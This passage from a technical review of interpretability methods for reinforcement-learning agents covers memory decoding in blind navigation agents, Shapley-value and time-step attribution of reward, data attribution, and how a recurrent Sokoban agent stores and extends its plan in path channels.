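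| Decoding test | Trained agent's memory | Untrained network's memory |
|---|---|---|
| Blind agent, overlap | 32.5% | 12.5% |
| Sighted agent, overlap | 40.1% | 42.9% |
| Sighted agent, balanced accuracy | 61.8% | 53.1% |

A raw decoding score means little without an untrained baseline. The sighted agent's overlap of 40.1% was higher than the blind agent's 32.5%, but a network with random weights scored even higher. The two measures give conflicting results on whether training helped, and Wijmans and colleagues call the evidence inconclusive. They suspect that a camera makes the task easy enough to solve without a detailed map.

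Training clearly changed what the blind agent's memory holds, but it is less clear that the memory holds a floor plan. The decoder had learned from many houses what rooms usually look like. When an agent had followed one wall, for instance, the decoder often drew a second wall parallel to it, as in a corridor. Wijmans and colleagues acknowledge that predicting unvisited places requires this knowledge as well as the memory. A memory that stored only the route, in an easily decoded form, might therefore produce much the same plan. One could check this by training the same decoder on the agent's true list of positions instead of its memory.

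The memory holds much of the route. Another decoder estimated where the agent had been 100 steps earlier with an average error of 1.0 metre, compared with 3.2 metres when it received a hidden state from a different episode. It did worse on excursions, and Wijmans and colleagues conclude that the agent forgets these detours and keeps what is relevant to reaching the goal, so the map depends on the goal. This would help explain why the successors skipped the loops. One expert who used DRLViz suspected something similar of the Doom agent, which entered the same dead end twice.

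I think the evidence for forgetting is suggestive, but the dependence on the goal needs a more direct test. A loop is harder to reconstruct than a straight stretch, so a memory that stored every position with the same low precision could also produce larger errors on loops. The researchers could move one trained agent along the same path twice, giving it different goal coordinates each time, and compare the decoded maps, since any difference would come from the goal.

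### What a perfect list of frames would miss

If history attribution worked perfectly, without the fading and smearing that affect gradients through memory, it would score each of the about 1,000 position readings that preceded a blind agent's decision to turn left at step 1,000. Many of the scores might be small, and all could be correct.

Now suppose the agent tried to move east at (3, 0), (3, 1) and (3, 2), and its position didn't change each time. Each reading is just a pair of coordinates, so inferring a wall along x = 3 requires comparing the readings before and after each attempt, then combining the three failures. The wall explains the later left turn, but it can't receive a score because it isn't an item in the history.

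Another agent might have found the same wall by bumping into it at three other places. The two lists of important readings would have nothing in common, although both agents had inferred the same wall and made the same turn because of it. Knowing that the agents have inferred the wall also lets us predict what either would do if it approached from a new direction or had a different goal, which we can't do from a list of scores for one turn.

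A memory is often meant to combine the past in this way. In theory, an agent can discard its history once it has a belief state, the probability of each situation it might be in given everything so far. *Why Linear Recurrent Memory Works in Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Eberhard and colleagues, 2026) proves that a simple linear memory can compute the belief state exactly, up to a softmax, when situations follow one another deterministically. Many histories can lead to the same belief state, and the best action is then the same for all of them.

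*From Memories to Maps* (Fang and Rajan, 2025) uses history attribution and also examines the network's internals. The agent is a three-layer transformer that receives a record of another agent's exploration of an unfamiliar maze, with one entry per move, then chooses the best action from a given position. The entries were scored with integrated gradients, a method that accumulates gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one. Entries near the agent and near the goal scored highly, and those in between scored little or nothing.

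The attribution was useful evidence against the idea that the agent traces the whole route at decision time, and the agent could still choose correctly when the researchers blocked its access to the entries in between. But the scores did not show how it found the way. In open grids, linear decoders could read the agent's position and its angle to the goal from the second layer, and blocking access to entries near either end did the most damage there. Fang and Rajan propose that the network represents the maze as a flat map and the agent heads in the goal's direction. Consistent with this, the agent took shortcuts in over 60% of tests, compared with 2% for a chance policy.

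The network seems to work differently in branching mazes. A decoder could tell from an entry's internal activations whether the move lay on the path from the maze's root to the reward, which was information the original entry did not contain. When the researchers let the last layer use only entries about the current position, its output did not change, but it got worse when they also excluded the entries on that path. An entry can therefore matter because of information the network later computed and stored with it, as well as the move it originally recorded.

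### Decodable information need not be used

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) gives a tiny example of a probe that succeeds on information the network doesn't use. A network receives three numbers, i, j and k, and computes three internal ones:

a = i + j,  b = i + j + k,  c = k

Its output is b. A probe can read i + j perfectly from a, but changing a does not affect the output.

Trained networks can behave in the same way. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) found that networks that process sentences can encode linguistic properties their task doesn't need. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, reviews experiments in which removing a property from a network's activations did not necessarily hurt performance much, even when a probe could read that property accurately. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, studied an image network that counts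 objects. In its final layers, a probe could read the total count with over 90% accuracy from the part of the network representing a single object, but replacing that part with its counterpart from an image with a different count left the answer unchanged. In the middle layers, the probe did poorly, but the same kind of replacement changed the answer. So a weak probe result is not good evidence that a network doesn't use a property.

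The collision probe of Wijmans and colleagues is open to this objection. A linear probe could tell from the agent's hidden state whether it had just hit something, with 98% accuracy, and ten of the state's 3,072 numbers were enough for 96%. They compare this with 50% for random guessing, but always giving the more common answer may score higher than 50%. Even a perfect score would not show whether the agent uses those ten numbers to steer. One could test this by setting them to their "no collision" values after a bump and checking whether the agent keeps pushing at the wall.

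A powerful probe may also compute some of the information it reports, rather than just read it from memory. McMillen and Yilmaz (2026), in *Grid or Nodes?*, tested a model that tracks moving blocks after they leave a camera's view. Its memory is a grid in which each cell stands for a patch of floor. A linear probe that examined one cell at a time found 66% of the out-of-view blocks, while a large convolutional probe that used the whole grid found 89%. To find the extra blocks, the larger probe had to combine cells or process their contents further. The floor-plan decoder for the blind agents was also a large convolutional network.

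The timing of a probe also matters. *CORA* (2026) tests agents that see a ball or a key at the start and must later go down an empty corridor to the matching object. A linear probe on the final hidden state identified the object 98.8% of the time for the paper's own memory design and 80.2% for an agent built on Mamba, another recurrent design. But the agent may be able to see the matching object by the last step, so the probe could succeed without any memory of the start. Probing halfway down the corridor would avoid this.

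The controls in the blind-agent study partly address the objection. The untrained network shows that the information isn't simply a by-product of feeding the frames through an LSTM. The transplant provides stronger evidence, because the stored information changes where a successor walks. But the successor learned to use the memory during its own training, so it resembles a probe that outputs a route. The transplant therefore shows that the memory can guide navigation, but not that the first agent used the same information in the same way.

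A stricter test would use only the original agent, without the successor. It would take the agent's hidden state from one house, insert it back into the agent at the same coordinates in another house, and check whether the agent avoids walls that exist only in the first. Wijmans and colleagues did not run this test, although their window ablation shows that the original agent depends on old frames in some form.

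Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Maps in Language Models*, intervened on the original network. They trained small language models on written walks around a 4 × 4 grid, with random names for the squares and a compass direction for each move. To complete a loop correctly, a model has to identify which named square it has returned to. They then zeroed the internal activations of all past direction words from a chosen layer onward. For loops of 4 to 12 moves, a model trained on random walks failed almost completely when the zeroing began in the early layers, but scored 100% when it began at the eighth of its twelve layers. A probe's ability to read the squares' coordinates also levelled off at the eighth layer.

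By that layer, any information the model still needed from the list of moves was already stored elsewhere in its activations. This ablation result agrees with the probe result and makes it much more likely that the model used the same coordinates the probe found, though it doesn't prove it.

### Agents that may not build a map

Wijmans and colleagues suggest that maps may be a natural solution to navigation, but later results make this look less general. Baumgartner and colleagues also trained models to give the shortest path between two squares, and these models kept relying on the direction words through all twelve layers. Only the model trained solely to continue random walks had a map that did not depend on those words.

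Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025), in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, trained recurrent agents to find food and water and avoid predators in a 96 × 96 world while seeing only a 9 × 11 window of it. Linear decoders could recover where an agent had been 50 to 100 steps earlier, relative to its starting point, and where it would be a similar number of steps later. But these agents were also trained to predict their own position. Without that objective, decoding fell to chance. The agents then did worse in large worlds but about as well in small ones, so they could manage in small worlds without a linearly decodable position.

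The foraging agents may have differed from the blind agents because they received different inputs. The blind agents received their exact position at every step and only had to remember where they had been, whereas the foraging agents had to work out their position from their own movements and what they could see. Training on reward alone apparently did not teach the foraging agents to represent their position in a form that a linear decoder could find.

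## Attributing reward instead of the next action

The methods so far explain what an agent does at one moment, or what it remembers. But training favours actions for the reward they bring, often much later, so one may also want to know which parts of the input help the agent earn that reward. Maps of the action probabilities or the value estimate don't answer this question about the return.

Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, separated these three targets. They gave each a full definition two years later, in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025). They describe the agent's situation, or state, as a list of features, such as its x and y coordinates. Shapley values then share out a total among these features. The three targets differ in f(C), the output when only the features in a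 subset C are known:

- For the action, f(C) is the average probability of that action over all the states that match the current one in the features C, weighted by how often the agent visits them.
- For the value estimate, f(C) is the average estimate over the same states.
- For the return, f(C) is what the agent would go on to earn if it had to act on C alone whenever it was in the current state, and could see everything in all other states. When it sees only C, it uses the averaged action probabilities.

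The Shapley values add up to f(all features) − f(no features). For the action and the value estimate, f(no features) is the agent's overall average, so the Shapley values show how the current state differs from a typical one. For the return, they show how much the agent gains by seeing its current state.

### A grid where North is always best

In one of the 2023 examples, the agent moves on a grid of four squares, two by two, with the goal just above the top row. Each move costs 1, and reaching the goal earns 10. From the bottom row the agent earns 8, and from the top row 9. The best move is North everywhere. For the bottom-left square, the three versions of f are:

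| Features known | Probability of North | Value estimate | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 8.5 | 8 |
| x only | 1 | 8.5 | 8 |
| y only | 1 | 8 | 8 |
| Both | 1 | 8 | 8 |

With two features, a Shapley value is the average of what the feature adds on its own and what it adds to the other feature. For the value estimate, y gets ½(8 − 8.5) + ½(8 − 8.5) = −0.5 and x gets 0. Both coordinates get 0 for the action and for the return, because the agent would go North without seeing either.

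The −0.5 correctly explains the estimate, since y shows that the agent has further to go than average. But the agent would earn just as much without knowing y. Beechey and colleagues argue that earlier researchers who applied Shapley values to value functions had therefore not explained performance. The red value maps of Atari agents have the same limitation, since a region can be bright only because it helps predict reward.

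The opposite can happen in noughts and crosses. A perfect agent always draws against a perfect opponent, so its value estimate is 0 in every position and all nine squares score 0 for that estimate. But when the agent must block or lose, the opponent's two marks have the highest scores for the return.

### Two dice

The 2025 paper also explains the value estimates of an agent that plays a dice game. The agent rolls two dice and may then re-roll either, both or neither. After each choice the game ends with a probability of 0.5, and the agent earns 1 if the dice add up to at least 10. These are the estimates for two states:

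| Dice | Both known | First only | Second only | Neither | Score of first | Score of second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 6 | 0.67 | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.66 | −0.22 | +0.23 |
| 1 and 1 | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.66 | −0.15 | −0.15 |

The estimate for a 3 and a 6 is almost exactly average, but the scores show that the bad 3 and the good 6 cancel out. In all 36 states, a die has a negative score exactly when the best policy re-rolls it. Beechey and colleagues describe that policy as keeping 5s and 6s and re-rolling everything else. But it must also keep a 4 beside a 6, which already add up to 10, because the estimate of 0.67 is only possible if the agent keeps both. By the same method, that 4 scores about +0.015, so it fits the pattern too.

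The score matches the action in this game, but the two don't always match. In the grid, y has a negative score in the bottom row, yet the agent goes North in both rows.

### Credit for a feature the network ignores

All three definitions need an assumption about how the agent would behave if some features were missing. Beechey and colleagues illustrate this with a car that follows road signs showing an arrow and a distance. At the first junction, left and right lead to the destination by equally long routes, so the sign affects the turn but not the return. At the second, a wrong turn ends the journey. The car earns 9 if it can read the sign and 4 on average if it guesses, and the difference of 5 is divided between the arrow and the distance.

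If the car uses only the arrow, we would expect the arrow to get all 5. The averaging method gives 2.5 each to the arrow and the distance, because on this route the sign that shows 2 miles always points left. Knowing the distance is therefore enough to work out what the car would do, whether or not its network uses the distance. Filling in missing features from unrelated states instead gives a score of 0 to any feature the network ignores. But this creates signs that never occur on the route, such as a right arrow with 2 miles, much as blurring creates frames that could never appear in a game.

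### Recorded futures and re-run futures

An agent's action changes what it sees next. Hiding a feature in a recorded episode while keeping the later frames unchanged shows only how the network responds to that recording. Measuring how the feature affected the agent's reward requires letting the episode continue from the changed action.

The two can even differ on whether a feature helps. Suppose a lamp signals that an agent should pick up a key, and picking it up gives a reward of -1. At the next step, the agent can open a door for a reward of 10 if it has the key, and otherwise gets nothing. The agent always takes the key when it can see the lamp, and takes it half the time when it can't.

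| Condition | Expected return | Credit for the lamp |
|---|---|---|
| Lamp visible | 9 | n/a |
| Lamp hidden, recorded future kept | 9.5 | −0.5 |
| Lamp hidden, episode re-run | 4.5 | +4.5 |

With the recorded future, the second frame shows the key in the agent's hand and the door opens, even when the agent left the key behind. Half the time, the agent avoids the penalty for taking the key and loses nothing, so the lamp seems harmful. In the re-run, half the episodes end at a locked door because the agent doesn't have the key.

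The 2025 framework defines the return using re-run futures. It also hides features at every visit to a state, which can give a very different result from hiding them for one time step. In another of the paper's grids, the agent gets a return of 6 from its first square by going East. Without its coordinates, it chooses East only one time in seven, and otherwise walks into a wall, loses 1 and stays where it is. Its coordinates remain hidden while it is on that square, so it needs seven tries on average to go East, and its average return falls to 0. If the coordinates were hidden for only one step, the average return would be about 5.1.

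One can also hide a feature throughout the episode, as the 2023 paper does to measure the feature's importance to the whole task. Suppose a car earns 8 if it turns correctly at two junctions, with a sign at each, and guesses when it can't see a sign. Hiding one sign lowers the return to 4, and hiding both lowers it to 2. Each sign is worth 4 on its own, but the pair is worth 6, so one can't add up single-step scores to get a feature's value over an episode. If the agent has memory, the researcher also has to decide whether to remove the sign from the agent's hidden state.

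### The cost of re-running

Scoring an action or a value estimate requires only the network's outputs for states the agent has visited, but scoring the return requires new episodes or a model that predicts how they would go. With n features, hiding a subset in one state at a time creates a slightly different policy for each subset and state, or 2ⁿ × (number of states) policies. Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, use a small version of the code-breaking game Mastermind with 8 features and 53 states, which makes 13,568 policies. Hiding the same features in every state needs only one policy per subset, or 256, but those policies differ more from the agent's normal behavior, so its recorded experience is less useful for evaluating them.

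Beechey and Şimşek avoid evaluating each policy separately by training one network to predict the return, with the state to be explained and the subset of visible features as extra inputs. In the small game, its mean squared error fell below 0.01. Training on the agent's old experience was faster than collecting new episodes, but it works only if that experience covers the states the altered policy would reach. Errors also accumulate because the network relies on another model's prediction of how the agent acts with features missing.

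Their largest game has 36 features and at least 2.8 × 10¹¹ states. For that game, they explained only the action probabilities and could not check the scores against exact values. An Atari frame of 80 × 80 pixels has 6,400 inputs, so trying anything similar would require grouping the pixels first.

### Which time steps decided the result

Shapley values for the return score the features of one state, so they don't show which moments of an episode led to a win or a loss. *EDGE* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2021) scores the time steps instead. It needs only recordings of the agent's states, actions and final rewards, not access to its network.

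They train a second model to predict an episode's final reward. A recurrent network encodes each step, and a Gaussian process, a statistical model based on similarities between examples, turns the encodings into one number per step, fₜ. It takes into account similarities between steps and between whole episodes. When the reward is a continuous number, the prediction is a weighted sum:

predicted reward = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + w_T f_T

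The weight wₜ is the importance of step t. In the main version, the weights are the same for all episodes, so step 40 has the same importance whether the agent wins or loses. To explain a single episode, Guo and colleagues add steps strongly correlated with the highly weighted ones. In another version, a small network computes the weights for each episode.

In a Pong episode that the agent won, the model highlighted the moments when the agent hit the ball. In one that the agent lost, the model highlighted the last few steps, when the agent missed. A miss predicts a lost point very well, but the mistake may have come earlier. Guo and colleagues say that the agent was caught out of position, which must have happened before the miss.

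Because the model learns from recordings, its weights can reflect correlation alone. Guo and colleagues therefore tested the weights by re-running episodes rather than editing actions in the recordings, since changing an action would also change the states and actions that follow. They replayed an episode up to the longest unbroken stretch of important steps, replaced the actions in that stretch with random ones, and let the agent finish the game. An explanation scored well if randomizing a short stretch changed the reward a lot. EDGE did best in all three main games.

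They also picked 30 time steps that were often important in won games and forced the agent to act randomly at those steps in new games. In Pong, the agent's win rate fell by 65 percentage points when EDGE chose the steps and by 30 when the next-best method did. In two simulated-robot games, the drops were 35 points for EDGE and 34 for the next-best method in one, and 43 and 41 in the other. These differences are smaller than the variation between runs. The results table doesn't include a test with 30 randomly chosen steps, so it is hard to tell how much of the drop in win rate depended on which steps were chosen.

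These tests show that the agent's actions at the chosen steps affect the result, but not what in the frame led to those actions or whether the agent's network represented the later reward. The approach also needs episodes with different outcomes. *Know your Trajectory* (2025), which ranks whole episodes using Q-values and closeness to the goal, reports that its rankings explain less when a fully trained agent produced all the episodes, because most of them are about equally good. It leaves the search for critical moments within a single good episode to future work.

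### Attributing a decision to training experience

The reward that shaped a decision may also lie in past episodes that the agent trained on. *Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories* (Deshmukh, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2023) attributes an agent's action to groups of those episodes. The agent is trained with offline reinforcement learning, so it learns from a fixed set of recorded episodes, or trajectories, and never collects its own.

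A sequence model summarises each trajectory as a list of numbers, and a clustering algorithm groups similar trajectories. The researchers then remove one cluster at a time and train a new agent on the rest. To explain the original agent's action in a given state, they find the clusters whose removal changes that action most. If several tie, they choose the one whose removal changes the data least.

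In a small grid world with 60 trajectories and ten clusters, removing a cluster changed 2% to 14% of the agent's choices. Only three clusters received an attribution. According to Deshmukh and colleagues, the influential clusters were about reaching goals and avoiding lava. Some decisions depended on trajectories that never came near the agent's current square, an influence that a saliency map can't show.

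The results for the Atari game Seaquest are much less convincing. Removing any of the eight clusters changed between 90% and 94% of the agent's actions. Seaquest has 18 actions, so an agent that chose at random would differ from the original about 94% of the time. The retrained agents therefore agreed with the original little more often than chance. The two clusters that received the most attributions, 31% and 26%, were the two whose removal changed the data least, and agents trained without them had slightly higher estimated returns. A useful control would be to retrain on all the data with a different random seed. If that changed as many actions, the missing clusters would explain very little of the change.

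As with the dog's two ears, removing one cluster at a time can also make both seem unimportant if they teach the same move.

Deshmukh and colleagues asked ten people which trajectory best explained a move in the grid world. In 70% of cases, the participants picked one that the method had chosen. The paper counts the other 30% as human failures to identify what influenced the agent, which assumes that the method was right.

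Even a correct attribution of this sort explains where a learned behaviour came from, but not how the trained network produces the action. It may also be too coarse. Rishav, Nath and colleagues (2025), in *Behaviour Discovery and Attribution for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a long trajectory can contain several behaviours, so they attribute actions to shorter segments instead.

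### When the agent collects its own data

Most of the agents in the earlier sections learned online, from experience they gathered during training. Removing a piece of that experience changes the policy, which then gathers different experience. *Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories* leaves this case to future work. *A Snapshot of Influence* (2025) addresses it one training round at a time, scoring each record in the latest batch by whether learning from it pushes the network towards a chosen action or a higher return.

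A sample's effect in a single round can be misleading. *RL-IF* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) shows two samples from a spacecraft-landing game that seem harmful at first but help over more rounds. The paper separates two ways a sample can have a lasting effect. The sample changes the network's weights, which alters how the network learns from later data, and it changes which data the agent collects.

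In *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning*, Rege (2026) compares the effect of weakening one training experience while keeping all later data fixed (a recorded future) with the effect of weakening it and letting the agent collect new data (a re-run future). Rege gives an example in which the two effects have opposite signs, as they did for the lamp, and proves that knowing the effect for every possible recorded future is not enough in general to work out the re-run effect. The re-run effect can be worked out from recordings if the agent affects its future data only through its choice of actions, the probabilities of those choices are known, and the recordings cover the actions that the altered agent might take.

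Including a sample's effect on later data may sometimes make little difference in practice. Liu and colleagues compared their scores with the effect of removing groups of samples and retraining, using the changed policy to collect new data. For a simulated four-legged robot, the rank correlation was 0.192 when the scores included the effect on later data and 0.191 when they left it out. A method that ignored later training had a correlation of 0.055. But the test covered only two consecutive rounds, so the agent's experience had little time to diverge, and a correlation of 0.19 leaves most of the variation between groups unexplained.

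## A Sokoban agent that carries a plan in its memory

In the puzzle game Sokoban, one careless push can make a level unsolvable long before the agent would have earned the reward for finishing it. A good move therefore depends on the moves that will follow. For one type of Sokoban agent, researchers have read the upcoming moves from its hidden state, changed them, and worked out from the weights how the network produces them. Unlike the blind agents, which needed memory because their frames contained so little, this agent sees the whole puzzle in each frame. It still relies on memory because working out a solution often takes it longer than one frame.

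### A puzzle with nothing hidden

In Sokoban, the player pushes four boxes onto four target squares on a small grid. Walking into a box pushes it one square ahead, unless a wall or another box is in the way. The player can't pull, so a box in a corner stays there. Every frame shows the position of every object, and the same move from the same position always has the same result. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) uses a version in which the player loses 0.1 points for each step, gains 1 for pushing a box onto a target, loses 1 for pushing it off, and gains 10 for finishing the level.

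Guez and colleagues introduced the agent's design, the Deep Repeating ConvLSTM (DRC), in 2019. The version that researchers have studied most, DRC(3,3), has three recurrent layers and runs through all of them three times for each frame. Each layer's hidden state has the same layout as the board, with 32 numbers for every square. The network updates a square's numbers mainly from those of the square itself and its eight neighbours. If e is the encoded frame and h(n, d) is the hidden state of layer d after pass n, the update has this form (leaving out some details of the LSTM):

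h(n, d) = F_d( e, h(n, d − 1), h(n − 1, d) )

Each layer combines the frame, the output of the layer below and its own state from the previous pass. The first layer has none below it, so it receives the top layer's output from the previous pass. After the third pass, a final block of layers turns the top hidden state into action probabilities and a value estimate. The hidden state then carries over to the next frame.

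A DRC agent learns Sokoban from reward alone, on 900,000 levels, and plays it at least as well as MuZero. Programs such as MuZero choose moves by running a search procedure that their designers wrote, but a DRC agent has no such procedure and no built-in simulator of the game.

### The same frame, a different decision

Guez and colleagues found that their agents solved more levels if they had to wait before moving. During these "thinking steps", the network receives the first frame repeatedly and the game ignores its actions. According to Taufeeque and colleagues, six thinking steps raise the success rate of DRC(3,3) by 4.7%. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) gives the same figure for an agent that receives the first frame ten times. Performance drops slightly beyond 16 steps.

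This is a problem for attribution. Let o be the first frame and zₖ the hidden state after k thinking steps, so that the agent's action is π(o, zₖ). Suppose the agent would push a box to the left if it took no thinking steps, and to the right if it took five. The frame is the same in both cases, so the change in action must come from the difference between z₀ and z₅, which a single-frame saliency map can't show.

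History attribution doesn't help much either, because every earlier frame is a copy of the current one. It can divide the credit among the copies, but the sixth copy added no information about the level and only gave the network three more passes.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, designed levels that show what the extra passes achieve. Each level has a corridor with one entrance, and a box and its target at the far end. A second target lies on the entrance square, with a box beside it. Pushing that box onto its target is the obvious first move, but it blocks the corridor for good, so the agent has to push the box out of the way instead.

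| Corridor length in squares | 2 | 6 | 10 | 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking steps needed to solve at least half the levels | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

(The paper's text gives the second length as 4 in one place, but the researchers built corridors of 6.) Every four extra squares required one more thinking step, or three passes. We would expect this if the network's computation moved along the corridor at a roughly steady speed and detected the danger only when it reached the entrance.

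### Walking in circles to gain time

Agents don't normally get thinking steps, but they sometimes create their own. Taufeeque and colleagues noticed in 2024 that their agent would walk in a loop and return to the same square without touching a box. The loop leaves the board unchanged, and each step carries a penalty of 0.1. They found 13,702 such loops on medium-difficulty levels, and most began within the first five steps.

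They suspected that the agent had learned to pace to gain computing time. Using a probe that reads the agent's plan, they found that plans improved by 0.96 percentage points per step during loops and by 0.60 at comparable steps outside them. This is weak evidence on its own, because plans at the start of a loop were worse, with a score of 51% against 68%, and so had more room to improve.

Interventions provide better evidence. Six forced thinking steps removed about 75% of the early loops. When the researchers replaced each loop with the same number of thinking steps, the agent then followed its original route for at least 30 steps in at least 60% of levels. They also trained new agents that could stand still for a smaller penalty than moving. The smaller this penalty was, the more often the agents stood still, while the total number of steps they spent looping or standing still stayed about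 the same.

A saliency map for one of these steps would show which pixels made the agent more likely to choose "left" over "right". The map could be correct, but the direction hardly mattered, because the agent would usually have reached the same solution if it had stood still instead.

### Arrows on the floor

To find out what the network computes in this time, Bush and colleagues guessed that it might store its plan as labels on squares. They defined two labels for each square:

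- Will the agent step onto this square again, and if so, from which direction next time?
- Will the agent push a box off this square again, and if so, in which direction next time?

The answer to each question is up, down, left, right or never, and can be determined only from the rest of the episode. The researchers trained linear probes to predict the answers from the hidden state. The smallest probe reads the 32 numbers that one layer holds for one square. As a baseline, they trained the same kind of probe on the raw frame.

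The table shows F1 scores for all three layers. An F1 score combines how often a probe's answer is right with how many of the true cases it finds. Each score is an average over the five answers, calculated from the paper's results for each answer, so the very common "never" doesn't dominate.

| What the probe reads | Agent's steps, hidden state | Agent's steps, raw frame | Box pushes, hidden state | Box pushes, raw frame |
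|---|---|---|---|---|
| One square | 0.80 to 0.86 | 0.23 | 0.87 to 0.93 | 0.25 |
| A patch of 3 × 3 squares | 0.88 to 0.90 | 0.46 | 0.94 to 0.95 | 0.52 |

The raw-frame baseline is easy to beat, because a probe that receives only one square's contents has no information about the rest of the level and can't predict where a box is going. An untrained network would have been a stricter control, as it was in the blind-agent study, because it would mix in some information from nearby squares. Bush and colleagues did probe copies of the agent saved early in training. The scores rose over the same period in which the agent began to benefit from thinking steps, so training clearly contributed.

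They also tested whether the agent stores its plan as a list of its next ten actions. Probes that read a whole layer predicted these actions only a little better than probes on the raw frame. The plan is therefore less like a list of actions than a set of directions marked on the squares of the board. On hard levels, a similar probe for such directions, which Taufeeque and colleagues trained on their own agent, correctly predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps in advance.

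Bush and colleagues then gave their agent five thinking steps (15 passes) in each of 1,000 episodes and decoded the arrows after each pass. The arrows matched the agent's later behaviour increasingly well. This measures only how well the plan predicts the agent's actions, and an agent could commit to a bad plan. But the agent also solves more levels after thinking, so at least some of the changes to the plan are improvements.

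### Sending the agent the long way round

A probe can read information that a network doesn't use, so Bush and colleagues edited the arrows to see whether the agent would follow them. For each answer, the probe has learned a list of 32 weights, w. Adding w to the hidden state g at a square strengthens that answer there:

g′(x, y) = g(x, y) + w

The researchers built 200 levels with a short and a long route for walking to the boxes, and 200 with a short and a long route for pushing a box. Without intervention, the agent took the short route. They added "never" to squares on the short route and an arrow at the start of the long route, and counted a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. As a control, they added random lists of weights of similar size.

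| Layer edited | Agent's route | Random control | Box's route | Random control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random edits succeeded surprisingly often. With only two routes available, anything that disrupts the short one may send the agent along the other. The random results for the agent's route also had standard deviations of 33 to 38 points across the five sets of weights, so some random edits must have worked most of the time. The box result for layer 3 is the most convincing because random edits there almost always failed.

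In these levels, the edits made the agent's play worse. The researchers also tried to improve its play in another 200 levels, each with a box at a corridor entrance. The agent solved none of these without thinking steps and most of them with a few. When the researchers added an arrow that took the agent into the corridor, or one that pushed the box aside, it solved many of the levels without thinking steps. This result seems more informative than the shortcut experiments, because disrupting the network at random is more likely to spoil a route than to solve a puzzle.

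These levels are all simple and purpose-built. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues ran a harder test on thousands of positions from difficult levels. They edited the hidden state just enough to raise the probe's output to a chosen strength. Changing a box arrow changed the push as intended 49.3% of the time. Many of the failures came from edits that directed a box somewhere it would get stuck. When they tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any sensible one worked, the success rate was 82.5%. For the agent's own steps, the two rates were only 7.1% and 20.7%.

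The low figures for the agent's steps seem to conflict with the 98.8% that Bush and colleagues achieved. The two groups trained separate agents and edited them differently, and the type of level probably matters too. The 2025 paper suggests that arrows for the agent's steps affect its actions only when it isn't pushing a box. In the levels with two walking routes, the agent is walking when it has to choose between them. In a random position from a hard level, it may be pushing a box, in which case the box arrows determine its action.

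### A channel for each direction

In a 2025 paper, Taufeeque and colleagues looked for the plan without probes. DRC(3,3) has 96 channels, 32 in each layer, and each channel holds one number per square. The researchers inspected all of them by hand and found that many, which they call path channels, contain the arrows directly. In a "box right" channel, for example, a high value at a square means that when a box is there, the agent will push it right.

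| Type of channel | Number |
|---|---|
| Box movement in one direction | 20 |
| Agent movement in one direction | 10 |
| Several directions combined | 29 |
| Next action | 8 |
| Positions of targets, boxes or the agent | 8 |
| No clear meaning | 21 |

The first three types make up the 59 path channels. To test whether the agent stores its plan in them, the researchers erased the values some channels had carried over from earlier and made the network recompute them without that history.

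| Channels erased | Fall in solve rate |
|---|---|
| All 59 path channels | 57.6% |
| 37 path channels chosen at random | 41.3% |
| The other 37 channels | 10.5% |

Erasing 59 channels could do more damage than erasing 37 because there are more of them, so the fair comparison is between 41.3% and 10.5%. The test also erases only stored information. The eight next-action channels are essential, and editing them changed the agent's move as intended about 99% of the time. But the network can recompute the next action from the plan at each step, so erasing their old values does little damage.

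Directly editing the box channels changed the agent's pushes 86.3% of the time, slightly more than the 82.5% with the probe. For the agent's steps, direct editing raised the rate from 20.7% to 53.2%. The researchers think the probes did worse because they also gave weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan.

The channels can also store more than one planned move for the same square, whereas a square on a floor has room for only one arrow. Suppose the agent will push one box right from a square and, twenty moves later, another box down from the same square. Short-term channels hold moves up to about ten steps away, and long-term channels hold moves roughly 10 to 50 steps away. At first, a long-term channel holds the later push. Once the agent has made the first push, the later one also appears in a short-term channel.

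### How a route grows

Individual channels have meanings, so researchers can read the weights between them as rules. These weights form small grids called kernels, which determine how the values around a square affect that square on the next pass.

The network builds a route from both ends. Its first kernels respond to boxes and targets in the frame and put initial arrows beside them. Other kernels then extend the arrows. After pushing a box one square right, the agent may push it right again. One set of kernels therefore copies values in the "box right" channels one square to the right, extending the route forward from the box, and another set copies them one square to the left, extending a route backward from the target.

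Take a box on square 0 of a row and a target on square 6. The full plan needs a right arrow on each square from 0 to 5. If the kernels extend a route by exactly one square per pass, it fills in like this:

| Pass | From both ends | From the box only |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 and 5 | 0 |
| 1 | 0, 1, 4 and 5 | 0 and 1 |
| 2 | 0 to 5 | 0 to 2 |
| 5 | 0 to 5 | 0 to 5 |

Searching from both ends takes two passes instead of five. The real network has three layers, so it can cover more than one square per pass. Bush and colleagues had already suspected that the network searches from both ends when they watched the decoded arrows spread, and the kernels show how it does this.

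Other kernels let a route turn a corner by copying values from one direction's channels to another's. These kernels have smaller weights, so the network tends to continue a route straight until something blocks it. At walls and other obstacles, the network puts negative values in the path channels, which stop the route.

The negative values also remove dead ends. The kernels copy negative values as well as positive ones, so a strong negative value at a wall spreads back along the route that led there and cancels the route's arrows. In one 20 × 20 level, the network extended a route backward from the target, straight through a junction and around a corner, until the route hit a wall. Negative values then spread back to the junction and weakened the arrows there. This let a route grow in the other direction, and it eventually joined the one coming from the box.

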